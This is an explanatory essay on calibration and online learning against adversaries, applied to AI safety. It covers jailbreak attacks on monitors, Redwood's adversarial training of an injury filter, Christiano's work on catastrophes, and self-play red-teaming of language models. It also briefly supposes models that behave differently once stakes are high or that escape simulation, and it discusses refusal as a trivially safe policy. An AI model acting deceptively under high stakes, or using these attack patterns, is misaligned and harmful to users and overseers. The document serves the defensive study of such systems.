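Rain widens one gap and narrows the other, and dry weather does the reverse, so the rainmaker can't do much damage either way. A forecaster who was certain to say 50 per cent would risk a rise of 6.25. But if the rainmaker saw which forecast was drawn, it would make rain after 40 per cent and keep the day dry after 50 per cent. Both gaps would then grow, and the expected rise would be about 4.7.

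A variant that uses the average error of each forecast instead of the gap keeps the long-run calibration score at or below 1/(2N) on a grid with steps of 1/N, or 0.05 when the steps are 10 percentage points. No procedure can guarantee a lower score on the same grid, because the chance of rain might always lie halfway between two forecasts.

When there are more than two outcomes, Foster and Hart get the random forecast from von Neumann's minimax theorem for zero-sum games. If the forecaster knew the probabilities with which the rainmaker would choose tomorrow's weather, it could announce the nearest forecast on its grid and expect little calibration error. The theorem implies that some random forecast does as well without this knowledge. The rainmaker must not see the drawn forecast before choosing the weather, because it could then choose weather that makes the forecast wrong, just as a rock-paper-scissors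 player who sees the opponent's move can beat it.

Foster and Hart point out that "forecasting" is a misnomer here and suggest "backcasting" instead, because the procedure repairs the forecaster's record and doesn't predict anything.

### Forecasts that can be public

The score used so far treats forecasts of 29.99 and 30.01 per cent as unrelated. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, imagine a forecaster who announces 30.01 per cent on 200 days, 10 of them rainy, and 29.99 per cent on another 100 days, 80 of them rainy. The calibration score is a terrible 0.33 or so. Yet all the forecasts were close to 30 per cent, and it rained on exactly 30 per cent of the days (90 of 300), so the bad score doesn't matter to someone who would act the same way on both forecasts.

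Continuous calibration, which Foster and Hart introduced in 2021, lets such errors cancel. It divides each forecast among several bins, in shares that change continuously with the forecast. For example, with a bin at every multiple of 10 per cent, a forecast of 43⅓ per cent could count two thirds towards the 40 per cent bin and one third towards the 50 per cent bin. A forecaster is continuously calibrated if the average error tends to zero for every such system of bins.

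The forecaster no longer needs to randomise. If the two bins have gaps of 3 and −6, it can announce 43⅓ per cent, because the gaps weighted by the shares cancel: ⅔ × 3 − ⅓ × 6 = 0. If it rains, the gaps become about 3.38 and −5.81, and if it stays dry, 2.71 and −6.14. The sum of squared gaps rises by 0.18 or 0.10 respectively, and this holds every time, not just on average. Even if the rainmaker sees the forecast in advance, it cannot raise the sum by more than 0.18.

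Foster and Hart call a forecast "leaky" if the opponent sees it before acting. A deterministic procedure that is continuously calibrated remains so when its forecasts leak, because the opponent could have calculated them anyway. For example, if the opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent, and only then, a forecaster can alternate between 49.99 and 50.01 per cent, so that half the days are rainy and every forecast is close to 50 per cent.

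With two outcomes, a suitable forecast is easy to find because the weighted gap changes continuously with the forecast, so the forecaster only has to find a point where it crosses zero. If it never does, forecasting 0 or 100 per cent works. With more outcomes, Foster and Hart use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a compact convex set to itself leaves at least one point in place.

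Rounding a public forecast privately and at random is enough to recover classic calibration. Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* describes a deterministic forecaster that announces a number such as 0.8606, which each listener privately rounds to 0.87 with probability 0.06 and to 0.86 otherwise. The rounded forecasts are classically calibrated, up to an error about as large as the rounding. Rounding 43⅓ per cent to a multiple of 10 in this way gives 40 per cent with probability ⅔ and 50 per cent with probability ⅓, which is the random forecast from the hedging example. The opponent may know the forecast almost exactly, as long as the direction of rounding stays hidden.

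### What happens when players respond to the forecasts

Suppose that each player in a repeated game forecasts what the others will do and plays a best response. Foster and Vohra showed in 1997 that if the forecasts are classically calibrated, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Calibration means that over all the rounds in which a player forecast p and chose action a, the others' play matched p on average. Since a is a best response to p, the player couldn't have gained by replacing a with another action in those rounds. This is the condition for a correlated equilibrium, but it applies to the record as a whole and doesn't guarantee anything about play in any particular round.

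Foster and Hart get a stronger result from continuous calibration. All players use the same deterministic forecast, which covers everybody's play. Each player responds with a mixture of actions that is almost a best response and that varies continuously with the forecast. The argument has three steps:

1. Whenever the forecast is close to some c, the players use nearly the same mixtures, β(c).
2. Calibration requires average play in those rounds to be close to c, so c and β(c) must be nearly equal if the forecast comes up often.
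3. The players are then using mixtures that are nearly best responses to one another, so they are close to a Nash equilibrium.

This holds in all but a share of rounds that shrinks to zero, so in the game with two weak points the defender would guard point 2 with probability close to ¾ in most rounds. With Hedge, the defender's probabilities can keep swinging, and only their average settles at ¾. Kakade and Foster, who proved an earlier version, note that if a game has several equilibria, play may move from one to another indefinitely.

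But the forecast reveals only the probability of guarding each point, and the defender still draws the actual position in private. The result also requires the attacker to use the same forecasts and respond to them smoothly. Otherwise, the forecasts remain calibrated, but play may not approach an equilibrium.

Foster and Hart describe the two kinds of calibration as belonging to separate "universes":

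| | Minimax | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Classic | Continuous |
| Forecasts | Random, with a hidden draw | Deterministic, so they may leak |
| Equilibrium reached | Correlated | Nash |
| When | On average over time | In most rounds |

The minimax column uses the same tools as no-regret learning, and the fixed-point column uses the same kind of theorem used to prove that some model meets the equilibrium condition. Random rounding connects the two by turning a fixed-point forecast into a classically calibrated one.

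### How long calibration takes

For rain and other yes-or-no events, the weaker requirement can also be met faster. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (2024) gives a simple deterministic forecaster whose forecasts, after T rounds, would have to change by a total of at most 2√T + 1 to become perfectly calibrated. The average change per forecast is therefore at most about 0.01 after 40,000 rounds, even if the opponent sees every forecast in advance.

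*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, November 2026) proves that no forecaster, even a randomized one, can improve on the order √T. In the proof, the opponent makes rain more likely when it has rained more than forecast, and less likely when it has rained less. To cancel the accumulated error, the forecaster then has to announce probabilities that are wrong in a way the score measures. If the forecaster lets the error build up instead, the opponent fixes the weather for all remaining rounds so that the error can't shrink. A fair coin wouldn't be enough for the proof, because a forecaster facing one can cancel past errors with slightly biased forecasts that incur very little penalty.

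Classic calibration takes longer. For more than two decades, the best known upper bound on the total error (the calibration score times T) was of order T^(2/3), until Dagan and colleagues improved it slightly in 2025. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit improvement, to about T^0.6629. Ignoring constants, this reduces the time needed for a score of 0.01 from a million rounds to about 860,000. The proof uses a minimax argument that doesn't provide an efficient algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives an efficient forecaster that also beats T^(2/3). The best known lower bound is of order T^0.54389, or about 24,000 rounds for the same score, so researchers still don't know the true rate. All of these results assume that the opponent can't see the current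 forecast.

### Many possible outcomes

Forecasting becomes much harder when there are many outcomes, as when a system assigns a probability to every possible next word. In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, Hazan and Kakade study weak calibration, a close relative of continuous calibration. They show that if a deterministic forecaster could reach a low error in total time polynomial in the number of outcomes and the precision, it could be used to find approximate Nash equilibria efficiently. Every problem in PPAD would then have an efficient randomised algorithm, which researchers think very unlikely.

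The proof runs the forecaster on a two-player game. In each round, both players draw their moves from smoothed best responses to the current forecast. After enough rounds, the best responses to the forecast from a randomly chosen round form an approximate Nash equilibrium more than half the time. A forecaster whose forecasts are safe to publish could therefore be used to find such an equilibrium, which is a hard problem.

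Peng notes that this proof depends on determinism, and gives a random forecaster that avoids the obstacle when the permitted error is fixed. Each day the forecaster picks one sub-forecaster at random from a collection. Each sub-forecaster reports how often every outcome occurred in a recent window, and the windows have different lengths. A sub-forecaster does badly if the frequencies keep changing from one part of its window to the next. But then the outcomes within each part must be more predictable than those in the window as a whole, and sub-forecasters with shorter windows can take advantage of this. Predictability can improve only by a limited amount, so most window lengths must work well.

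With d outcomes and a permitted score of ε, older methods needed about (1/ε)^d days. Peng's method needs about d^(1/ε²), ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent, which is polynomial in d for any fixed ε. In October 2026, Fishelson and Mohri improved this to about d^(1/ε). Their forecaster stores weighted averages of past outcomes, with weights of 1, ⅓, ⅕ and so on, starting from the most recent. It draws its forecast from these averages, with probabilities that decline in the same way. The opponent may see the probabilities but not the draw.

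These improvements are large, but the bounds are still far too high to be practical. With 1,000 outcomes, a permitted score of 0.1 and all the unspecified constants set to 1, the three bounds are 10^1000, 10^300 and 10^30 days. They hold against the worst possible opponent, and ordinary data may require far fewer days. But Peng also proves that the number of days must grow faster than any polynomial in d if the permitted score shrinks like 1/d, so high accuracy can still take a very large number of days even with randomness.

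### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts often affect what they predict, and a rainmaker who reacts to them is an extreme case. Election forecasts affect turnout, and economic forecasts affect prices. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people's reactions can make them wrong. In 1954 Simon and, separately, Grunberg and Modigliani replied with fixed-point theorems showing that some forecasts remain accurate after people react to them, but they gave no efficient way to find such forecasts.

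*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can efficiently find calibrated prediction rules however people react to the forecasts, even if their reaction changes abruptly at a threshold. The forecaster runs a deterministic calibration procedure on the outcomes as they arrive, then draws at random from the prediction rules it used along the way. Farina and Perdomo's theorem about no-regret algorithms uses the same construction.

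Perdomo requires the forecasts to be right on average on each of a collection of tests, for example within particular groups of people. If the tests include one for each alternative forecasting rule, no alternative would have had a lower squared error on the outcomes that the forecasts brought about. So the forecaster meets the equilibrium condition, but another rule might still have a lower loss, because using it would bring about different outcomes.

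In his example, the chance of the event is one percentage point above any forecast of 50 per cent or less and one point below any higher forecast, so no single forecast is accurate. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 per cent and a number just above it is right on average, and passes every test that treats nearby forecasts alike. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecaster could get. A forecaster who always said 0 per cent would be wrong by one percentage point every time, but its expected squared error would be only 0.01.

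### Calibrated but uninformative

Even if the forecasts don't influence the outcomes, calibration is a weak sign of skill. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine weather that alternates between rain and no rain. One forecaster gives a 100 per cent chance of rain before each rainy day and 0 per cent before each dry one, while another gives 50 per cent every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

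The Brier score does distinguish them. It equals the sum of two parts:

- **Calibration**, here the average squared difference between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days it was used.
- **Refinement**, the average variance of the weather among days with the same forecast. It is low if the forecaster has sorted the days into groups that resemble each other.

The first forecaster has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25, all of it from refinement. A third forecaster, who says 75 per cent before rainy days and 25 per cent before dry ones, is badly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.0625, much better than the second, who is calibrated but always says 50 per cent.

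The third forecaster's mistake is also easy to correct. Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster said the same thing. Here, 75 per cent becomes 100 per cent and 25 per cent becomes 0 per cent as soon as each has been used once. They prove that this lowers any forecaster's Brier score by at least the calibration part in the long run, whatever the weather, and they call it "calibeating". The corrected forecasts may still be miscalibrated, but a randomized version of the method guarantees calibration, and a deterministic version guarantees continuous calibration.

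Calibration alone is not enough to judge a monitor that estimates how likely each request is to be an attack. If 1 per cent of requests are attacks, a monitor that outputs "1 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish attacks from other requests.

### Attackers who can see the model

An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights, or can query the model as often as needed, is much like a rainmaker who sees the forecast. Guarantees for deterministic procedures still hold against such an attacker, but guarantees for random procedures, like those for mixtures of models, hold only while the attacker can't see the result of the random draw.

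Continuous calibration is possible even when the opponent sees the forecasts, because tiny differences between forecasts hardly affect its score, but those differences can change decisions based on the forecasts. Suppose a company forecasts whether the next request from an account will be an attack, and blocks the request if the forecast is 50 per cent or more. The forecasts alternate between 49.99 and 50.01 per cent. An attacker who sees them sends an attack after each 49.99 and a harmless request after each 50.01. Half the requests are attacks, so the forecasts are continuously calibrated, yet the company lets every attack through and blocks every harmless request.

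Foster and Hart recommend continuous calibration for people whose decisions change gradually with the forecast, and suggest randomising near the boundary. If the company's probability of blocking rose steadily from 0 at a forecast of 45 per cent to 1 at 55 per cent, it would block about half of these attacks. It could make its forecasts public, but it would need to hide the random draw that decides each case.

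Forecasters also have an advantage that defenders lack, because for any probability of rain there is a forecast that matches it. Both the minimax argument and the fixed-point argument depend on this. A defender may know exactly which jailbreak is coming and still have no model that resists it. Calibration is compatible with bad outcomes, since a company that predicts attackers will succeed 90 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated if they do.

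A forecaster needs to hide little from its opponent because neighbouring forecasts are nearly interchangeable. Instead of choosing randomly between 40 and 50 per cent, it can publicly announce 43⅓ per cent. In the game with two weak points, the defender randomly chooses which point to guard, and it has no position in between that it could safely reveal. Two neural networks with different weaknesses are more like the two points than like neighbouring forecasts, since averaging their weights doesn't usually give a network that behaves like a mixture of them.

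## When a single failure is too many

Some failures, such as giving someone working instructions for a biological weapon, are so catastrophic that a developer can't accept even one. Neither a no-regret guarantee nor an equilibrium condition rules them out. A regret bound limits a total, regardless of when the failures happen. The Hedge bound of 107 extra breaches in 10,000 attacks would still hold if all 107 came on the last day, with none before it. The equilibrium condition requires only that no alternative would do better on the current attacks. If one attack works on every model the developer could deploy, every model is a best response to it, so the developer meets the condition while failing every time.

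*Low stakes alignment* describes a setting in which something like a regret bound is enough. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but it adapts if the developer keeps retraining it. The total harm is small as long as no single decision matters much.

### How small risks add up

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

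| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

To keep the total risk at 1 per cent over a million attempts, the developer needs each attempt to have about a one in 100 million chance of succeeding.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either side. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has a flaw that every attempt would expose, and otherwise it has none. A hundred attempts are then no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that exactly one of 100 candidate prompts works. A prompt picked at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time, but an attacker who tries each prompt once is certain to succeed.

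### Errors at the worst time

In *Handling adversarial errors*, another essay on Arbital, Paul Christiano accepts that a good learner makes a limited number of mistakes and asks what happens if they come at the worst possible moment. The limit is also weaker than it sounds, because it counts only mistakes that the learner receives feedback on. If people review a random 1 per cent of its decisions, about 99 bad decisions go unnoticed for each one that is counted, so a limit of ten mistakes allows about 1,000 bad decisions. If the developer trains a model and then releases a fixed version, there is no limit on the mistakes it makes after release, because it no longer learns from them.

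Christiano illustrates this with a training scheme he had proposed. A person asks the system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the person asks the same question about each half of the range and rewards the first answer if the three are consistent. The person then picks one half and repeats the process until one number is left to check by hand. Suppose the system treats 1 as prime and makes no other mistake. Its answer for the whole range is wrong, but all its answers are consistent with one another. The check reaches the number 1 only about once in 8,000 tries, so the system will give about 8,000 wrong answers before anyone corrects its one mistake.

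He also gives two reasons errors might actually come at the worst time, and admits both are outlandish. Training might select a model that performs well only because this helps it survive, and that behaves differently once the stakes are high. Or a system might come to believe it is in a simulation that is about to end. The timing problem is less speculative with jailbreaks, because an attacker who finds a working prompt can save it until it will do the most damage.

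Christiano doubts that anyone can learn to control when errors happen, so he prefers to build systems that can survive a few badly timed ones, but this approach works only where a few errors are survivable.

### Hardening

In *Learning with catastrophes*, first posted in 2016, Christiano (2019) considers errors that are not survivable. An agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, the developer can ask an oracle, such as a quality analyst, whether a real or invented transcript is catastrophic. After deployment there is no time to ask, and a single catastrophic transcript means failure. The aim is to make failure very unlikely while earning about as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

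With unlimited access to the oracle, the developer can "harden" any online learning algorithm by doing the following before each episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.

For a competent learner, this process ends. The number of catastrophic transcripts it produces is at most the time the learner needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. This again limits the total number of mistakes, but hardening makes them happen in training, where they do no harm.

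The difficulty is the exponential search in step 1. If a user sends ten messages and each could be any of 1,000, there are already 10^30 possible conversations.

Adversarial training approximates the search. A second agent, the adversary, plays the part of the environment and tries to cause a catastrophe. Whenever it succeeds, the developer adds the transcript to both agents' training data, as a failure for the first agent and a success for the adversary. The real episode begins only after the adversary has failed a chosen number of times in a row. The hope is that if the adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real environment can't either. Christiano sees serious problems with this method and doesn't think it can work on its own, though he expects it to combine well with others.

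A run of failed attacks is fairly weak evidence of robustness. If the attempts are independent, 1,000 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million failed attempts, and even then the result applies only to attacks like those the adversary tried.

Christiano also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah called this assumption somewhat strong. If the environment can do anything computable and the oracle judges only outcomes, some environment will produce a catastrophe regardless of what the agent does. So either the environment must be limited, or the oracle must also judge the agent's decisions. Another commenter, rmoehn, pointed out that Christiano's oracle does receive the agent's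 actions, and should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation it could fairly be expected to handle. Shah replied that the agent would then learn to avoid only catastrophes it could have foreseen.

A chat model has a trivially safe policy, which is to refuse every request. But attackers can split a request for a dangerous procedure into harmless-looking pieces, and the oracle then has to decide which answer, if any, was the terrible decision.

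### Redwood's injury filter

Christiano also proposed an early test of adversarial training for this purpose, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research carried out. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) treated a fictional injury as the catastrophe. One language model added a sentence to short stories, and a second, with 304 million parameters, blocked any continuation that it classified as possibly injuring a character.

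The researchers attacked the filter in three rounds and retrained it on the results each time. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter and suggested replacements for them.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
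|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a missed injury without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary continuations | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Attacks took about twice as long after the training, but the filter did no better on ordinary text. The low miss rate came largely from a very strict threshold, which blocked anything with an estimated injury risk above about 0.2 per cent. This also blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations, though human raters found the continuations that passed about as good as unfiltered text. Refusing a quarter of harmless requests would be a much bigger problem in a chat model, because the user can't just take another sample.

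The last row of the table took about 100,000 labelled continuations to produce, and a version of the filter from partway through training missed three injuries instead of two. A test of this size can't distinguish such filters or show that any of them is safe enough. At a miss rate of 2 in 2,447, the chance of missing at least one of 1,000 injuries is about 56 per cent.

Daniel Ziegler was blunter in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), writing that the team "fell well short" of its goal, a filter that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through. After the paper came out, a colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to find a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter had scored its risk of injury at 0.10 per cent. Ziegler also regretted that the team's first announcement was too positive.

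Ziegler suggests several reasons for the failure. The contractors mostly submitted borderline cases, so the filter never trained on the worst ones. The team updated the filter only once while collecting examples with the tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. He also suspects that the filter learned to recognise the style of the attacks. If so, the longer attack times partly reflect training on these attackers' style, and a new attacker might find the filter almost as weak as before.

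This result leaves open whether adversarial training can work. Ziegler attributes it partly to avoidable choices, and the filter was too small to learn much from the examples it had. The team also tried and failed to train a language model to find attacks, so the experiment depended on slow, expensive human work.

### Guessing where the risk lies

Developers can test more efficiently if they have some idea of where the failures are. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post about an idea of Jessica Taylor's, works out how much testing this could save.

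The learner has K models to choose from. During an exploration phase, it may try dangerous ones, because they act only in simulation or under review. It then has to pick one model to deploy. Model i's payoff on input x is

R(x, i) − C(x, i)/τ,

where R is the reward, which is at most b, C is the risk of catastrophe, and τ is the risk tolerance. With τ at one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs a million units of reward.

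A standard method tests the models on ordinary inputs. To find a model whose payoff is within ε of the best, it needs a number of tests proportional to K(b + 1/τ)²/ε², because a rare catastrophe can greatly change the average payoff.

The post's method draws a second input x′ for each test, from a distribution q̂ that represents the learner's guess about where model i is dangerous. It uses this input to estimate the penalty as

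w·C(x′, i)/τ, with w = p(x′)/q̂(x′).

Here p is the distribution of inputs after deployment, and the weight w corrects for testing dangerous inputs more often than they will occur. The model's score is its reward minus this penalty, which is capped at a(b + ε). The number a measures how good the guess q̂ is. For every input, q̂ must give at least 1/a of the probability given by q, the true distribution of inputs that lead to a catastrophe.

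The number of tests is now proportional to K(b + a(ε + b))²/ε², which doesn't depend on τ. With b = 1, ε = 0.1, a = 100 and τ = 10⁻⁶, the learner needs about 80 million times fewer tests, ignoring constants.

The cap doesn't hide the worst risks of any model the learner would choose. The post assumes that at least one model carries no risk, so the best score is at least zero, and any model within ε of it scores above −ε. Since such a model's reward is at most b, its average penalty must be below ε + b. The cap is large enough that a model whose true penalty exceeds it would still have an average penalty of at least ε + b after capping. So for any model that scores within ε of the best, the capped penalty equals the true one on average.

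*Online Learning 2* concedes that its premises are hard to meet. The learner has to know p, and its guess has to give some weight to every dangerous input for every model. An attack that nobody has thought of would get no weight. The exploration phase must also be harmless, and it would not be if a system could escape from its simulation.

A second model, also Taylor's idea, drops the separate exploration phase and the need to know p, and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks at each step. The learner picks an option at random, then randomly decides whether to explore or act. If it explores, it observes the reward and the risk but earns nothing and does no harm. If it acts, the payoff counts but the learner doesn't observe it.

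The learner explores more often when the risk is higher. If the penalty C/τ would exceed a limit z, it always explores instead of acting. Penalties for real actions therefore never exceed z, so the learner can run the algorithm EXP3 on losses capped at z without losing information. With z set to T^(1/6), the regret and the number of exploration steps after T steps are both of order T^(5/6), whatever the risk tolerance. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, this means about 100,000 exploration steps, or a tenth of the total.

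Here a regret bound does limit catastrophes, because a catastrophe lowers the payoff by 1/τ while the bound doesn't grow with 1/τ. Some option is always safe, so the learner's total payoff can't fall below zero by more than its regret. Its rewards add up to at most T, so its total risk of catastrophe is at most τ times the sum of T and the regret. With τ = 10^−20, about the size intended in the model, a million steps carry a total risk of around 10^−14, again ignoring constants.

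But the learner has to know how often to explore. For each choice, it needs an estimate that is never too low, and the estimates can't add up to more than a constant multiple of the ideal total. Defending against jailbreaks this way would require a detector that never underrates a dangerous request and seldom overrates a harmless one, and a developer who had one would already have solved most of the problem.

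### Asking for help

A learner that can't estimate the risk may be able to ask someone who can. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies a model in which the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It never observes the payoffs, but it can ask a mentor what to do.

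Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the agent's. If it is 0.01, the agent's chance is about 99 per cent of the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, whereas ordinary no-regret guarantees require only the average regret per round to do so.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe in round t is 1/(100√t) and the mentor is perfectly safe. Over 10,000 rounds, the average risk is about 0.02 per cent and the agent has about a 14 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Over a million rounds, the average risk falls to 0.002 per cent, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about two in a billion.

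The agent must also become self-sufficient, so the share of rounds in which it asks for help has to approach zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks so rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never causes one.

The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose the agent can ask 10,000 questions over 100 million rounds, and there are a million sections. It never asks about at least 99 per cent of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Under the proof's payoffs, each wrong guess has at most a one in two million chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent makes about 50 million of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

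The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn. Both results assume what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. This means that if the agent copies what the mentor did for an input a distance d away, its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round changes by at most L·d, for some constant L. In their example, a doctor who can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can probably ignore a similar 3.1 mm spot.

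The agent runs a version of Hedge over the possible policies and occasionally asks the mentor a question to update Hedge. It takes the action chosen by Hedge's policy only if the mentor has already chosen that action for a similar input. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity test limits the danger of each one. With a million rounds and inputs that vary along a single dimension, there are about 100 mistakes, each adding at most about L/10,000 to the risk, for a total of at most about L/100 (ignoring constants and logarithms).

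For inputs with n dimensions, the total regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again ignoring logarithms. Both get much worse as n grows. With ten dimensions, the agent asks roughly 720,000 questions in a million rounds, and halving the regret takes about two million times as many rounds. Language models represent text with thousands of dimensions, so the theorem supports asking about unfamiliar requests but doesn't give a usable guarantee for a chat model.

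The agent also needs a measure of distance that reflects danger. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether standard methods for detecting unusual inputs provide one. Jailbreakers would look for dangerous requests that score as familiar on such a measure.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also seek reward in a world where some actions are irreversible. In one example, an agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, it can only guess. Regret measured on the situations the agent actually reaches doesn't count the harm from a wrong choice, just as external regret doesn't count the damage from an attacker who reacts only to the defender's first choice. The paper therefore compares the agent with a mentor who starts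 from the same point and follows its own path, as policy regret does with an alternative model. It proves that the average regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help can both approach zero, under similar assumptions.

### Refusing when there is nobody to ask

Companies can't give every conversation a human supervisor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. In each round, the agent either follows an existing policy or does nothing, which always has a payoff of zero. The policy's payoff is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The agent knows that the policy works well on one familiar input, and that its payoff differs between any two inputs by at most L times the distance between them.

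They prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts in the first round, as standard bandit algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. They also show that caution isn't always enough. Suppose every input is at distance T from the familiar one, where T is the number of rounds. The policy's payoff might be 1 everywhere, in which case an agent that always abstains forgoes a total payoff of T. Or the payoff might fall steadily with distance, at rate L, in which case acting even once loses about L·T. The agent can't tell which is true without acting, so its regret can't be sublinear in both cases.

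The algorithm abstains whenever an input is farther than ln T from the familiar input, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, that distance is about 14. The algorithm divides the region within that distance into small cubes and acts in each cube until it has good evidence that the policy does harm there. Its regret is sublinear if the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. It still makes mistakes inside the region, but none can cause a loss much greater than L·ln T.

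Liaw and Plaut point out that no error in their model is permanently irreparable, since any fixed loss becomes negligible over enough rounds, but a catastrophe in the sense used here does not become negligible. The algorithm can also cause harm inside the trusted region to learn where the policy is unsafe.

For a chat model, abstaining means refusing. Attackers don't draw their prompts from a fixed distribution, so the regret guarantee doesn't cover those prompts, although the model would still refuse anything sufficiently unfamiliar. It would also refuse unusual requests from honest users, and it would never learn that it could have helped them, because a refusal gives no feedback on what would have happened if it had answered.

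## Training language models against a learning attacker

Since 2024, several research groups have trained language models against a second model that learns to attack them. As the defender improves, the attacker looks for new weaknesses, so the defender keeps facing new attacks. Some of these groups aim for a Nash equilibrium and prove that a defender that reaches it is safe, but it is much less clear that training reaches it.

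Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave an early example of this training in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*. An attacker writes prompts, a defender answers them, and a reward model scores the answers. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. The attacker also gets a bonus for prompts unlike its earlier ones. In one version of the game they analyse, an attacker without this bonus ends up sending the single most damaging prompt every time.

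Zheng and colleagues measure the distance from equilibrium by the Nash gap, which is the total that the two sides could gain if each changed its strategy while the other did not. In a zero-sum game, low regret on both sides makes this gap small, and they prove that it is at most of order 1/√T after T rounds. The proof applies to the average of the strategies used over those rounds, and it assumes that each side solves its problem exactly in every round. In their actual training, both sides solve their problems only approximately, and the developer keeps the last model rather than the average.

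### One model on both sides

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have a single model play both roles. Their method, Self-RedTeam, works as follows:

1. Take a request from a collection that is half harmful and half harmless.
2. Tell the model to act as the attacker and rewrite the request. It should disguise a harmful request, or make a harmless one look harmful, without changing what the request is really for.
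3. Give the result to the same model, now acting as the defender. The defender doesn't see the attacker's reasoning.
4. Use a separate classifier to label whether the rewritten request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
5. Update the model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely, using the results from both roles.

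The defender earns reward for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward is the opposite, so it can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. Without harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. Both roles earn a little extra reward for following a set format, and the attacker earns extra for preserving the intent of the original request. The training also includes ordinary conversations to keep the model pleasant to talk to.

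### The safety theorem and its premises

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. In the game they analyse, an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one scores between 0 and 1, and a refusal scores 0. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt.
2. An attacker who always sent that prompt would bring the average score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium score is −1.
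3. A defender that refused everything would score at least 0 against any attacker.
4. The defender would therefore gain by switching to refusals, which contradicts the assumption that this was an equilibrium.

Step 2 requires an attacker whose only aim is to lower the defender's score, so the game must be zero-sum. The extra rewards for format and intent break this condition. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as limits on the strategies each side may use. This makes the game zero-sum again, but the defender is safe only against attackers who respect the limits.

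One of the limits they suggest, that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, causes a problem for step 3 because it rules out a defender that refuses everything. The proof would then need another permitted defender that never scores below zero, and that defender would have to recognise harmful requests in any disguise. The problem disappears if wrong refusals are allowed but lose points, as in the training itself, and the penalty is no larger than the reward for a harmless answer.

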